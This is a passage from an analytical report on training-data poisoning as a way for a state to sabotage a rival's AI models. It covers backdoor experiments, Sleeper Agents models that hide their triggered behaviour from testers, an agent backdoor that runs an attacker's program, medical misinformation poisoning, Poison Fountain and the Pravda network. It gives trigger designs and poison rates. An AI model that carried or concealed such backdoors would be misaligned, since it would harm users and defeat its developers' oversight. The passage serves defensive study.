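Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful question. The trigger still affected these models, but it often made their text incoherent rather than harmful. Another plausible reason is that safety training directly counters harmful answers, whereas developers have no reason to train a model against gibberish triggered by a keyword they have never seen.

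In the 2024 study, the gibberish backdoor also survived post-training when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned (one million of 100 billion tokens), but not clearly at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This fits the later result, in which 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) succeeded. However, Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment could not separate the effect of the amount of poison from that of its share of the training data.

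*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is better known and more alarming. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to respond to a trigger by inserting security flaws into code or producing a fixed hostile phrase. The backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour. A developer whose tests found no bad behaviour could then wrongly conclude that the model had no backdoor.

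*Sleeper Agents* is weak evidence about poisoned web pages, though, because the researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning the model on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an attacker would have access to a model between pretraining and safety training. An insider might have that access, but a government that only changes public pages does not. The experiment does show that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor once a model has learned it thoroughly.

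### An agent that runs an attacker's program

In 2026 Hu and colleagues tested a far more harmful backdoor and planted it in pretraining, as a web saboteur would have to. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. Post-training had three rounds, using worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server in response to a trigger. The attacker could replace that program at any time without altering the model again.

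One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, which could occur naturally on the victim's computers. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests with such a path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. In a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

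The two tests used different tasks as well as different triggers, so the trigger alone does not explain the gap between the results. The path tests used requests to set up software, where running a remote script is plausible. For the rare string, the researchers excluded tasks involving downloads and installation. The poison was clearly responsible in both cases, since models trained without it never issued the command.

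Ordinary testing would probably have missed this backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. The backdoor also rarely activated at that stage, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format that the tests used. The first round of clean post-training, which was meant to make the model useful, raised the 32-attempt rate with the rare string from 0.4% to 13.1%.

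Most of these results used far more poison than the 250-document experiment. Some smaller runs by Hu and colleagues with the rare-string trigger show how quickly the attack weakens. The success rates below are for up to 32 attempts, measured at the end of post-training, and the token counts are approximate.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
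| 250 | 50,000 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 100 million | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The last row gives averages over three training runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also produced no successes at any of the three sizes.

The failures at 250 documents contradict Souly and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents. At about 200 tokens each, 250 of them held only an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. The 2,500-document runs are a fairer comparison. They used slightly more poisoned text than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues, and the best of them reached 1.4%. The stronger results took about half a million documents.

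These runs also don't settle whether a fixed number of documents is enough for this behaviour. Poisoning with the same 50,000 documents succeeded 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of the time in models of different sizes with different amounts of clean data. Each case was run only once, so chance could account for much of that spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the original 250-document result makes the poisoning of training data more plausible, but does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex routine for stealing data.

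The effect of model size is also unclear. At a fixed 0.1% poison rate, Hu and colleagues' attack became stronger as models grew, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. But Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a planted preference that needed no trigger. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after clean fine-tuning, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies tested different behaviours and used different training methods, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters.

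### Gibberish as a weapon

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a keyword is useful to researchers partly because the gibberish is easy to recognise, which also makes it a poor weapon. An engineer who gets a page of random symbols will try again and, if it keeps happening, look at what the failed requests have in common. Once the rival developer finds the keyword, it can use a simple filter to remove it from users' inputs while it works on the model. The developer loses some time and suffers some embarrassment, but its research can continue because the model works normally without the keyword.

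A government might still want such a fault for a particular moment, for example to disable an assistant that a rival's officials depend on during a crisis. The keyword would then have to reach many users' sessions at about the same time, and those users would have to lack another model to switch to. Anthropic mentions a narrower use, in which someone could put triggers on chosen websites so that models become unusable when they retrieve those pages. Some publishers might like to keep AI systems away from their content this way, but it would hardly set back the company that built the model.

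Subtle errors in code or the theft of research files would do more damage than gibberish, but both require the model to work competently while serving the attacker. Hu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this because the model outputs an attacker's command, but that command is a fixed string of text that the model can memorise. They did not test whether a model could learn to plant a different, well-hidden flaw in each program it writes. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a poisoned model put backdoors in code or bypass safety rules than to make it produce gibberish.

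### Who can present the trigger

Even a backdoor that survives all later training does nothing until the model receives its trigger. How hard it is to deliver the trigger depends on where the model runs.

Suppose a defence ministry uses a model on a closed network that accepts no queries from outside. A foreign agency could not type the keyword itself, so it would need an insider, or it would have to hide the keyword in something that staff bring in, such as a report or a piece of software. A trigger like Hu and colleagues' file path avoids this problem, because the ministry's own files could supply it. Even then, a command that fetches a program from an outside server will fail if the network has no outside connection. The agency also could not query the model to check whether the backdoor was there, and it might not even know whether the model had trained on the poisoned pages.

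A naturally occurring trigger also exposes the backdoor to the developer's own staff. If the trigger is the company's name in a file path, employees will probably set it off while testing the agent on their own machines. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command in about half of single attempts at the setup requests, so the backdoor would be hard to miss in regular use. A trigger tied to one organisation does help with containment, since most other people's files don't contain that name, but customers who install the company's software may have folders named after it.

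Anyone can type a trigger into a public chatbot, but only that person gets the gibberish. This access helps an attacker who wants to extract information from the model. Zhang and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model repeat private text, which could include the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. In models with more than a billion parameters, the backdoor extracted more than a handcrafted request did from clean models. Such an attack steals information but leaves the rival's model working. To affect other people, the attacker has to get them to enter the trigger, perhaps by spreading it in text they are likely to copy. The attacker can also use a public chatbot to check that the backdoor exists, but each check may leave the trigger in the company's records.

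Agents that read the web are the easiest to reach, because the attacker can put the trigger on a page and wait for an agent to open it. Hu and colleagues simulated this by placing the trigger, a rare string, in material such as a chat message or a log file, next to an unrelated task. At the 1.8% success rate for single attempts, if 10,000 agents each made one attempt under the same conditions, about 180 would issue the command. The attacker would not choose which ones, so a campaign against one company could easily hit other users of the same model.

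An attacker who can put text in front of an agent may not need a backdoor. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a page or message in the hope that the agent follows them, which requires no access to training data and no wait for the next model. Poisoning is worth the extra effort mainly if agents have learned to ignore such instructions but still react to a trigger that doesn't look like an instruction. Hu and colleagues' results do not show how often that would happen.

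Hu and colleagues consider it more practical for defenders to check an agent's actions before it takes them than to rely on clean training data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the command before it can do damage. They offer less protection when the harm lies in the agent's ordinary work, such as a subtle flaw in code that a tired reviewer approves.

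## Corrupting a model without a trigger

A government that uses poison that works without a trigger doesn't have to find a way to deliver one. It can target a model's knowledge of one field or its general ability. Researchers have damaged models' medical knowledge this way. A public campaign called Poison Fountain aims to cause general damage, but there is much less evidence that this works.

### False medical articles in an open collection

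In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues at New York University tested whether false articles in the training data could make a model give harmful medical answers. They used the Pile, an open text collection, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology news site TechSpot reports that the Pile held over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

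The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write the false articles. It produced 150,000 of them within 24 hours, according to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, describes one example, a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The team then trained models on altered copies of the Pile. According to TechSpot, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with false text. The resulting models gave more false answers on the chosen topics and also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the team had not targeted.

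In a further test, about vaccines, the researchers used less poisoned data. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, over 10% of the answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, and over 7% still did at 0.001%. Cutting the poisoned data by 90% therefore removed only about a third of the wrong answers. That could mean that tiny amounts of poisoned data are very effective, or that many of the wrong answers had other causes.

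The error rate of a clean model would settle this, but the study's best-known figure is too ambiguous to establish it. Tangermann quotes the paper as reporting that 0.001% of vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". If the increase is in percentage points, a clean model gave harmful answers a little over 2% of the time and the poison roughly tripled that, which would interest a saboteur. If the increase is relative, a clean model already gave harmful answers nearly 7% of the time and the poison added about a third of a percentage point, which would be lost among the model's ordinary mistakes.

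The 0.001% test replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate keeps the poison rate the same, so 20 times as much training text needs 20 times as many articles. The experiment itself altered copies of the Pile, although NYU Langone's summary describes the false text as going into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". A Chinese ministry has since used similar figures in a public warning, which a later section covers.

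### Why the medical tests missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team tried. Their errors were concentrated in topics that these broad tests barely cover. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which scored about the same on standard tests after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that hospitals shouldn't use benchmark scores as their main safety signal.

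Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by rewording the prompts and training the models further on instructions, but neither helped much. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a planted false fact could outlast clean post-training.

Checking the model's finished answers worked better. The team's program picks out medical terms in the output and compares the claimed relations between them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. It flags claims that the database does not support, so it doesn't need access to the training data or information about what the poisoner planted.

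It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a measure called recall. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, also gives its F1 score, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 85.7% and a recall of 91.9% imply a precision of 80.3%, though the review lists it as 81.3%. Either way, about one warning in five was a false alarm. That share would probably be larger in everyday use, where far fewer answers would be harmful than in a test built around poisoned models. The method also depends on a reliable database for the field. Medicine has several, but many technical subjects have none.

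### From vaccines to another technical field

A government might want a rival's models to give bad advice on how concrete hardens in cold weather. The medical study suggests that it could do this cheaply and that the usual tests would not detect it. A small subject might be easier to poison than vaccines, because there is less true text to outweigh the false. The 60 medical topics averaged about 233,000 references each in the Pile. Two thousand false articles would equal less than 1% of that number, but would nearly match the number of references to a subject that had only 2,300.

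However, Alber and colleagues put their articles straight into the training data. A government would first have to get its pages crawled and past the filters, and a sudden increase in articles about cold concrete could stand out because so few people write about it. NYU Langone says the team also showed how fake articles could be hidden in invisible parts of a web page, but showing how text could be placed is little evidence of how often a modern filtering pipeline would let it through.

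Model size adds more doubt, since a training run of 100 billion tokens is tiny by current standards. Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, and the larger ones learned the harmful behaviour significantly more easily. This conflicts with Graf and colleagues' result for a preference planted in pretraining.

People also check technical answers in ways that they can't check medical ones. A wrong formula gives an implausible result, faulty software crashes, and engineers who work with concrete can consult tables and building codes, but a reader may have no way to test a false claim about a vaccine. Errors are most likely to do harm when checking is slow or expensive, or when the person asking is a beginner.

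The hardest step in the inference is showing that the poisoning would slow the rival's AI project. Bad advice about concrete would harm builders and their customers, and it might embarrass the AI company, but it would not delay the company's next model. To do that, the false beliefs would have to concern something the project needs, such as how to build AI systems. The rival's staff are experts in that subject and run the code they are given, so they would have many chances to notice the errors.

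### Poison Fountain's faulty code

The organisers of Poison Fountain want to damage AI models in general. They launched the project in early January 2026 and have stayed anonymous. Futurism reports that the members work for major American AI companies, and Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that five people are involved. Both claims come from The Register's reporting.

Poison Fountain's website endorses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of the organisers told The Register that nobody can now stop the technology from spreading, and called the project a weapon. AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026), by contrast, describes supporters as website owners retaliating against crawlers that overload small sites and ignore requests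 to stay away.

Poison Fountain asks website owners to place links on their pages for crawlers to follow. The links lead to a practically endless supply of code that looks right at first glance but contains logic errors and other bugs. The organisers expect models trained on enough of this code to perform worse.

AI Minor News Flash, a weak source, reports that supporters aim to supply one terabyte of poisoned data a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four bytes per token, a terabyte holds about 250 billion tokens. If each page were as long as the documents in the 250-document experiment, that would make about 150 million pages a day, or 4.5 billion a month, around twice as many as Common Crawl releases in a month from the entire web. Although the organisers can generate that much text, they cannot make crawlers collect it.

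When the campaign launched, Futurism noted that it was unclear how many website owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. Later reporting describes what the campaign offers to crawlers but does not identify a model that got worse as a result. Better models have continued to come out, though this does not rule out a small effect.

People can mistake altered search results for a poisoned model. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it for a while. The answer appears to have been corrected since. AdNews presents this as poisoning of a language model, but a search summary draws on current web pages, so retrieval alone can explain the false answer. Reddit told AdNews that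 it had taken no action against the group because the posts were "clearly satire".

Critics of Poison Fountain doubt that much of its code ends up in training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and review data before training on it, and warns that any damage would also affect ordinary users. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 opened on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that fears of models decaying from bad data assume "zero agency on the part of the researchers", who can choose what they train on. Others observed that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning.

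In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, software runs the model's code and rewards the model when the code works. A habit of making logic errors, picked up from bad examples in pretraining, would lose rewards until it faded. This training would not correct a flaw that still lets the program pass its tests, such as a subtle security hole. But to do the damage its organisers want, Poison Fountain would have to make a model's code buggy in general, and the tests would catch that.

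The organisers also seem to have read too much into the research. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says that they took inspiration from studies of how practical it is to poison models with small amounts of malicious data. Small amounts can be enough to plant a backdoor, but that doesn't show they are enough to make a whole model worse.

### How much noise pretraining tolerates

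Web text has always contained rubbish, so researchers have reason to measure how much of it a model can tolerate. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on eight billion tokens. They mixed in sequences of randomly chosen tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, then measured each model's loss on clean text it had not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure used in the 250-document experiment, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

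With 5% noise, the loss rose by 0.2%. With 20%, it rose by about 1%, and training did not collapse. Part of this rise occurred because the models trained with noise saw less clean text in the same number of training steps. The gap shrank when the researchers compared models after equal amounts of clean training. Random noise therefore mostly wastes computing time. If 1% of the data in a 90-day training run is noise, the developer loses a little less than a day.

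The models' usefulness hardly changed either. When a simple classifier used the models' internal features on four text-classification tests, average accuracy was 71.16% for the clean model and 71.26% for the one with 20% noise. The noisy models predicted text from Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, slightly better than the clean one did.

Ru and colleagues explain the tolerance with a trade-off. Let α be the share of noise, p_c the probability that the model gives to the right next token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that the model can raise p_n by a small amount ε/k only by lowering p_c by ε. Because loss depends on the logarithm of each probability, this saves αε/(k·p_n) on the noise and costs (1 − α)ε/p_c on the clean text. Training moves the model in that direction only if the saving is larger, which means

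α·p_c > (1 − α)·k·p_n

Random tokens are almost impossible to predict, so p_n is tiny, but k is correspondingly large. The model would have to give up a lot of accuracy on clean text to get very slightly better at guessing noise. Below a certain share of noise, the best model for the mixed data is also the best model for the clean data.

The argument assumes that noise and clean text never share an opening, so the model can always tell which it is reading. That holds for a page of random symbols, but not for a fluent article with a false claim about vaccines, which begins just as a true one might. These results are good evidence that a saboteur can't wreck a model by flooding the web with gibberish, but they don't show whether well-written lies would work.

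*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) suggests that developers can make models further tolerant of corrupted data. In its experiments, models with 160 million parameters trained on text corrupted by replacing whole samples, shuffling tokens or damaging stretches within a sample. Training the models briefly on structured synthetic data beforehand lowered the final loss for all three types of corruption, and it helped more as the corruption increased. Random synthetic data did not help in this way.

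### Why false text has to outweigh the true

Plausible false text competes directly with true text on the same subject. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 passages with the correct melting point of tin, and a saboteur adds 100 passages with a wrong one. A model that fitted this data perfectly would give the wrong value a probability of

false / (false + true) = 100 / 10,100

or about 1%. Chatbots usually pick likely words, so nearly every user would still get the right answer. To make the wrong value the more likely one, the saboteur would need more than 10,000 passages.

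A backdoor does not have to compete with clean data, because no clean page contains the made-up trigger. The model learns how to respond to the trigger only from the poisoned documents, so an attacker needs just enough of them for the model to learn the response at all. This helps explain why a fixed number can be enough, regardless of the size of the training set.

Real models do more than count passages. They also generalise from related facts, which can weaken a lone falsehood or, as in the medical study, spread the damage to neighbouring subjects. Poison may also be more effective on questions where the true text is scarce or contradictory. But to degrade a model's overall performance, an attacker has to outweigh the correct text on thousands of subjects at once, including basic arithmetic and grammar, where the amount of correct text is enormous.

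The table compares the volume of poisoned text in a training run of 15 trillion tokens at a poison rate of 0.001%, the lowest in the medical study by Alber and colleagues, and at 1%. As in that study, it assumes articles of 500 tokens at a quarter of a cent each. It also assumes a monthly Common Crawl release of two billion pages.

| | 0.001% | 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tokens | 150 million | 150 billion |
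| Poisoned articles | 300,000 | 300 million |
| Cost of generating them | $750 | $750,000 |
| Equivalent share of one monthly crawl | 0.015% | 15% |
| Articles to publish if one in 100 reaches the training set | 30 million | 30 billion |

A government could easily afford either cost, so the main obstacle is the number of pages. Thirty billion pages would fill 15 monthly crawls and equal about a tenth of Common Crawl's archive. The government would have to spread them across a great many websites and vary them enough to avoid their removal as duplicates. This would be one of the largest publishing projects on the web, and it would be hard to hide from the developers it was meant to harm.

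Even then, poisoning 1% of the data might not work. In experiments by Ru and colleagues, 1% random noise did no visible harm to classification scores. Plausible falsehoods might do more damage per token, especially if they all concerned the same few subjects, but concentrating them would make the attack narrow again.

### What the developer can see and undo

Developers watch the loss throughout a training run. A large block of gibberish makes it jump because the model can't predict the text. Gibberish scattered evenly through the data gives a steadier and slightly higher loss, which is harder to spot. Ru and colleagues' 0.2% rise would be about 0.006 on a loss of 3, a typical value for a model as small as theirs. In the synthetic pre-pre-training experiments, repeated runs on the same clean data differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. A developer who trained two small models, one with a suspect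 source and one without it, would have a fair chance of seeing the difference, but a developer with a single very large run has no clean run to compare it with.

Loss is a poor way to detect well-written false articles, because they are about as easy to predict as true ones and so cause no jump in loss. Loss can also mislead about the effects of ordinary noise. When Ru and colleagues drew the noise from a narrow range of tokens, the model's loss on clean text was lower than with evenly random noise, but its average accuracy with the simple classifier fell to 69.78%, about 1.4 points below the clean model. The drop vanished with a more complex classifier. The effect is small and uncertain, but it is a reason to test a model's performance on tasks as well as its loss.

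ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) recommends regularly checking a model against trusted datasets to reveal anomalies caused by poisoned data. This should work well for detecting broad damage, because a saboteur trying to set the project back would have to weaken the model's mathematics, coding and reasoning, which developers already test.

A developer who notices a problem during training can resume from an earlier checkpoint instead of starting over. Checkpoints are copies of the model's parameters that training software saves regularly. Suppose a 90-day run starts using a new batch of web pages on day 45, and test scores start to fall by day 60. The developer can go back to the day 45 checkpoint, leave out the new batch and continue, losing 15 days of computing plus the time spent on the investigation.

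Going back to an earlier checkpoint works only if the poison arrived late. Developers usually shuffle their data, so poison mixed in from the start affects every checkpoint to some degree. The developer must then either retrain on cleaned data or continue training on clean text and hope the damage fades. Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*, quotes a researcher on the 250-document study as having "some preliminary evidence" that further training on curated, clean data weakens the poison's effects. Alber and colleagues' failed repairs don't contradict this, because instruction training uses much less text than continued pretraining and rarely covers the facts in question.

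Finding the cause may take longer than fixing it. Disappointing scores can come from a software bug, faulty hardware or a badly chosen mixture of data, and engineers would sensibly suspect these before a foreign government. To trace the fault to particular web pages, they may have to train a series of small models, leaving out a different source each time. The company can keep selling its previous model while its engineers investigate.

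## State content already in training data

Text that governments write, commission or control is already in the data that foreign companies use to train models. Two cases help in judging what a state could achieve by placing text there. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, seems to publish more for crawlers than for people. Chinese state media write for people in China, but their text has spread so widely online that it appears in training datasets used abroad.

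### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper of that name, started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* names Yevgeny Shevchenko as the network's founder and operator, citing a group of exiled Russians who advise Western governments. Shevchenko grew up in Crimea, went into web development and search-engine optimisation around 2010, and later worked briefly for a state IT company. How far the Russian government directs him is less clear. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), uses the cautious term "state-adjacent".

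The sites mostly copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that around 40 of the about 150 sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The Daily Declaration (2025) puts the network's reach at 46 languages and 49 countries or more.

Estimates of its output vary. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted over 10,000 articles a day and thought the true number was higher. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000. The German edition has published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but averaged only 100 a day in June 2026.

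The American Sunlight Project calls the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means trying to make large language models more likely to repeat a chosen view. Its researchers wrote more cautiously of "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Part of the case is that hardly anyone reads the sites. A data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR analysed hundreds of thousands of the German articles and concluded that the operators meant them mainly for chatbots. The English site also publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them easier to crawl.

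This evidence also fits an attempt to rank highly in search engines. Spam sites built for that purpose also publish in bulk, attract few loyal readers and provide sitemaps, and Shevchenko worked in search-engine optimisation. The network started seven months before ChatGPT came out, so its operators are unlikely to have had chatbots in mind at first, though they may have started targeting them later.

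The Pravda network can also get into training data through Wikipedia, which journalists have warned it exploits, according to Centrum.cz. A footnote linking to a Pravda article adds only the article's address to Wikipedia's snapshots, not its text. However, crawlers find pages by following links, and people may take the footnote as a sign that the source is respectable. A plausible footnote might also stay in place for months, so nobody needs to time it to a snapshot, as they might with a hostile edit.

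### Why the audits disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published the audit that drew wide attention to the Pravda network. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network's sites had spread. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) lists the ten, which included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of answers and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. These percentages match 151 and 82 answers out of 450, which would be three questions per claim for each chatbot. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources.

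A month later, a group of academics got a much lower figure. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025, four times each from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

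Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also didn't publish all its prompts or its scoring scheme, so outsiders couldn't check the 33% figure.

In the academics' own results, how often answers cited Pravda depended heavily on the prompt. Three prompts were about well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked, and by their breakdown none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five asked about details that appeared in Pravda stories but were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search finds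 whatever else exists.

Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to grooming, but both could be at work. A network that copies thousands of articles a day will fill some voids by accident, and a competent propagandist would look for them. Alyukov and colleagues argue, however, that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. They also acknowledge that 416 answers are too few to settle the question.

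Other checks in 2025 produced results closer to the academics'. In NewsGuard's May test of Pravda's claims, Claude repeated 3 of 45 and cited no Pravda site. UTS (2025) reports that an academic who informally retried some of NewsGuard's prompts in November also found no Pravda sources.

Tests in 2026 have ranged even more widely:

- In January, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in over 28% of answers in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The ten claims came from the news in general, not from Pravda in particular.
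- In July, the think tank Demos published a test of five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% supported or amplified the claims, according to Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that another 31% used them without saying where they came from.
- In August, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) says that the chatbots "did surprisingly well".
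- In October, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

The October figure doesn't mean that chatbots got much worse, because GDI, which studies disinformation, chose only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not. It also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model attributed the claim and warned about it. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated one, or about 34% of all its scored answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%. These are still poor results, but GDI used the hardest questions it could find.

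One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI asked Mistral this eight times and got four kinds of answer, from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence supported the claim. When auditors ask each question only once, their results can therefore depend on chance. Together, the audits suggest that people will seldom get Pravda's version when they ask about a famous event, but often will when they ask about a village that no one else has written about.

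### Search results or training data

Nearly all these findings concern retrieval. Meduza (2025) reported NewsGuard's first audit under a headline about training data, but it quoted NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots". A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has usually found it through a search. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye in July 2026, and Mistral's answer described the situation as of August, so the model almost certainly looked it up. Miller makes the same distinction about the Demos test, describing a method that works on the live web without changing the model.

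Visitor statistics also point to retrieval, because people reached News Pravda through links in Claude's answers. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that these links accounted for nearly a tenth of the site's referral traffic between October and December 2025.

Developers can at least block a known site from search. GDI tried this with Claude and a list of 191 sites. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the sites' claims either way (10 in one condition, 13 in the other). One possible reason is that sites missing from the list repeat the same claims, but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

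Evidence about training is much scarcer. The best comes from DFRLab, which searched Common Crawl for state-linked material and then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained Meta model without assistant training, had memorised it. DFRLab entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. Besides Pravda, the tests covered the Russian state broadcaster RT and two influence operations, the Russian Doppelgänger and the pro-Chinese Glassbridge.

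| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda site | 37 pages by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, because most pages are newer than the model's data |
| RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A Doppelgänger site, Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
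| Glassbridge news pages | Pages archived without their articles | No |
| Chinese state television's press release on a Glassbridge site | Archived with its text | Yes, almost word for word |

This shows that Pravda's pages reached a public archive. It doesn't show whether they survive into training data, because Llama's data ends in December 2023 and the network's pages hardly appeared in the archive before late 2024. DFRLab still expects the 40,000 pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and it cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough. But that finding concerns backdoors and doesn't carry over to Pravda's claims about Ukraine, which compete with an enormous amount of other reporting.

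The RT result is firmer, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce an article almost exactly unless the article, or a copy of it, was in its training data. The test does not show how the finished chatbot would answer a question about biolabs, since a model can complete a speech from memory and still say that the speech's claims are false.

The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that pages in Common Crawl don't always reach Meta's training data. That is generally true, since developers filter what they download, but this test doesn't prove it. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times, so the test could have missed the site's articles even if they were in the data.

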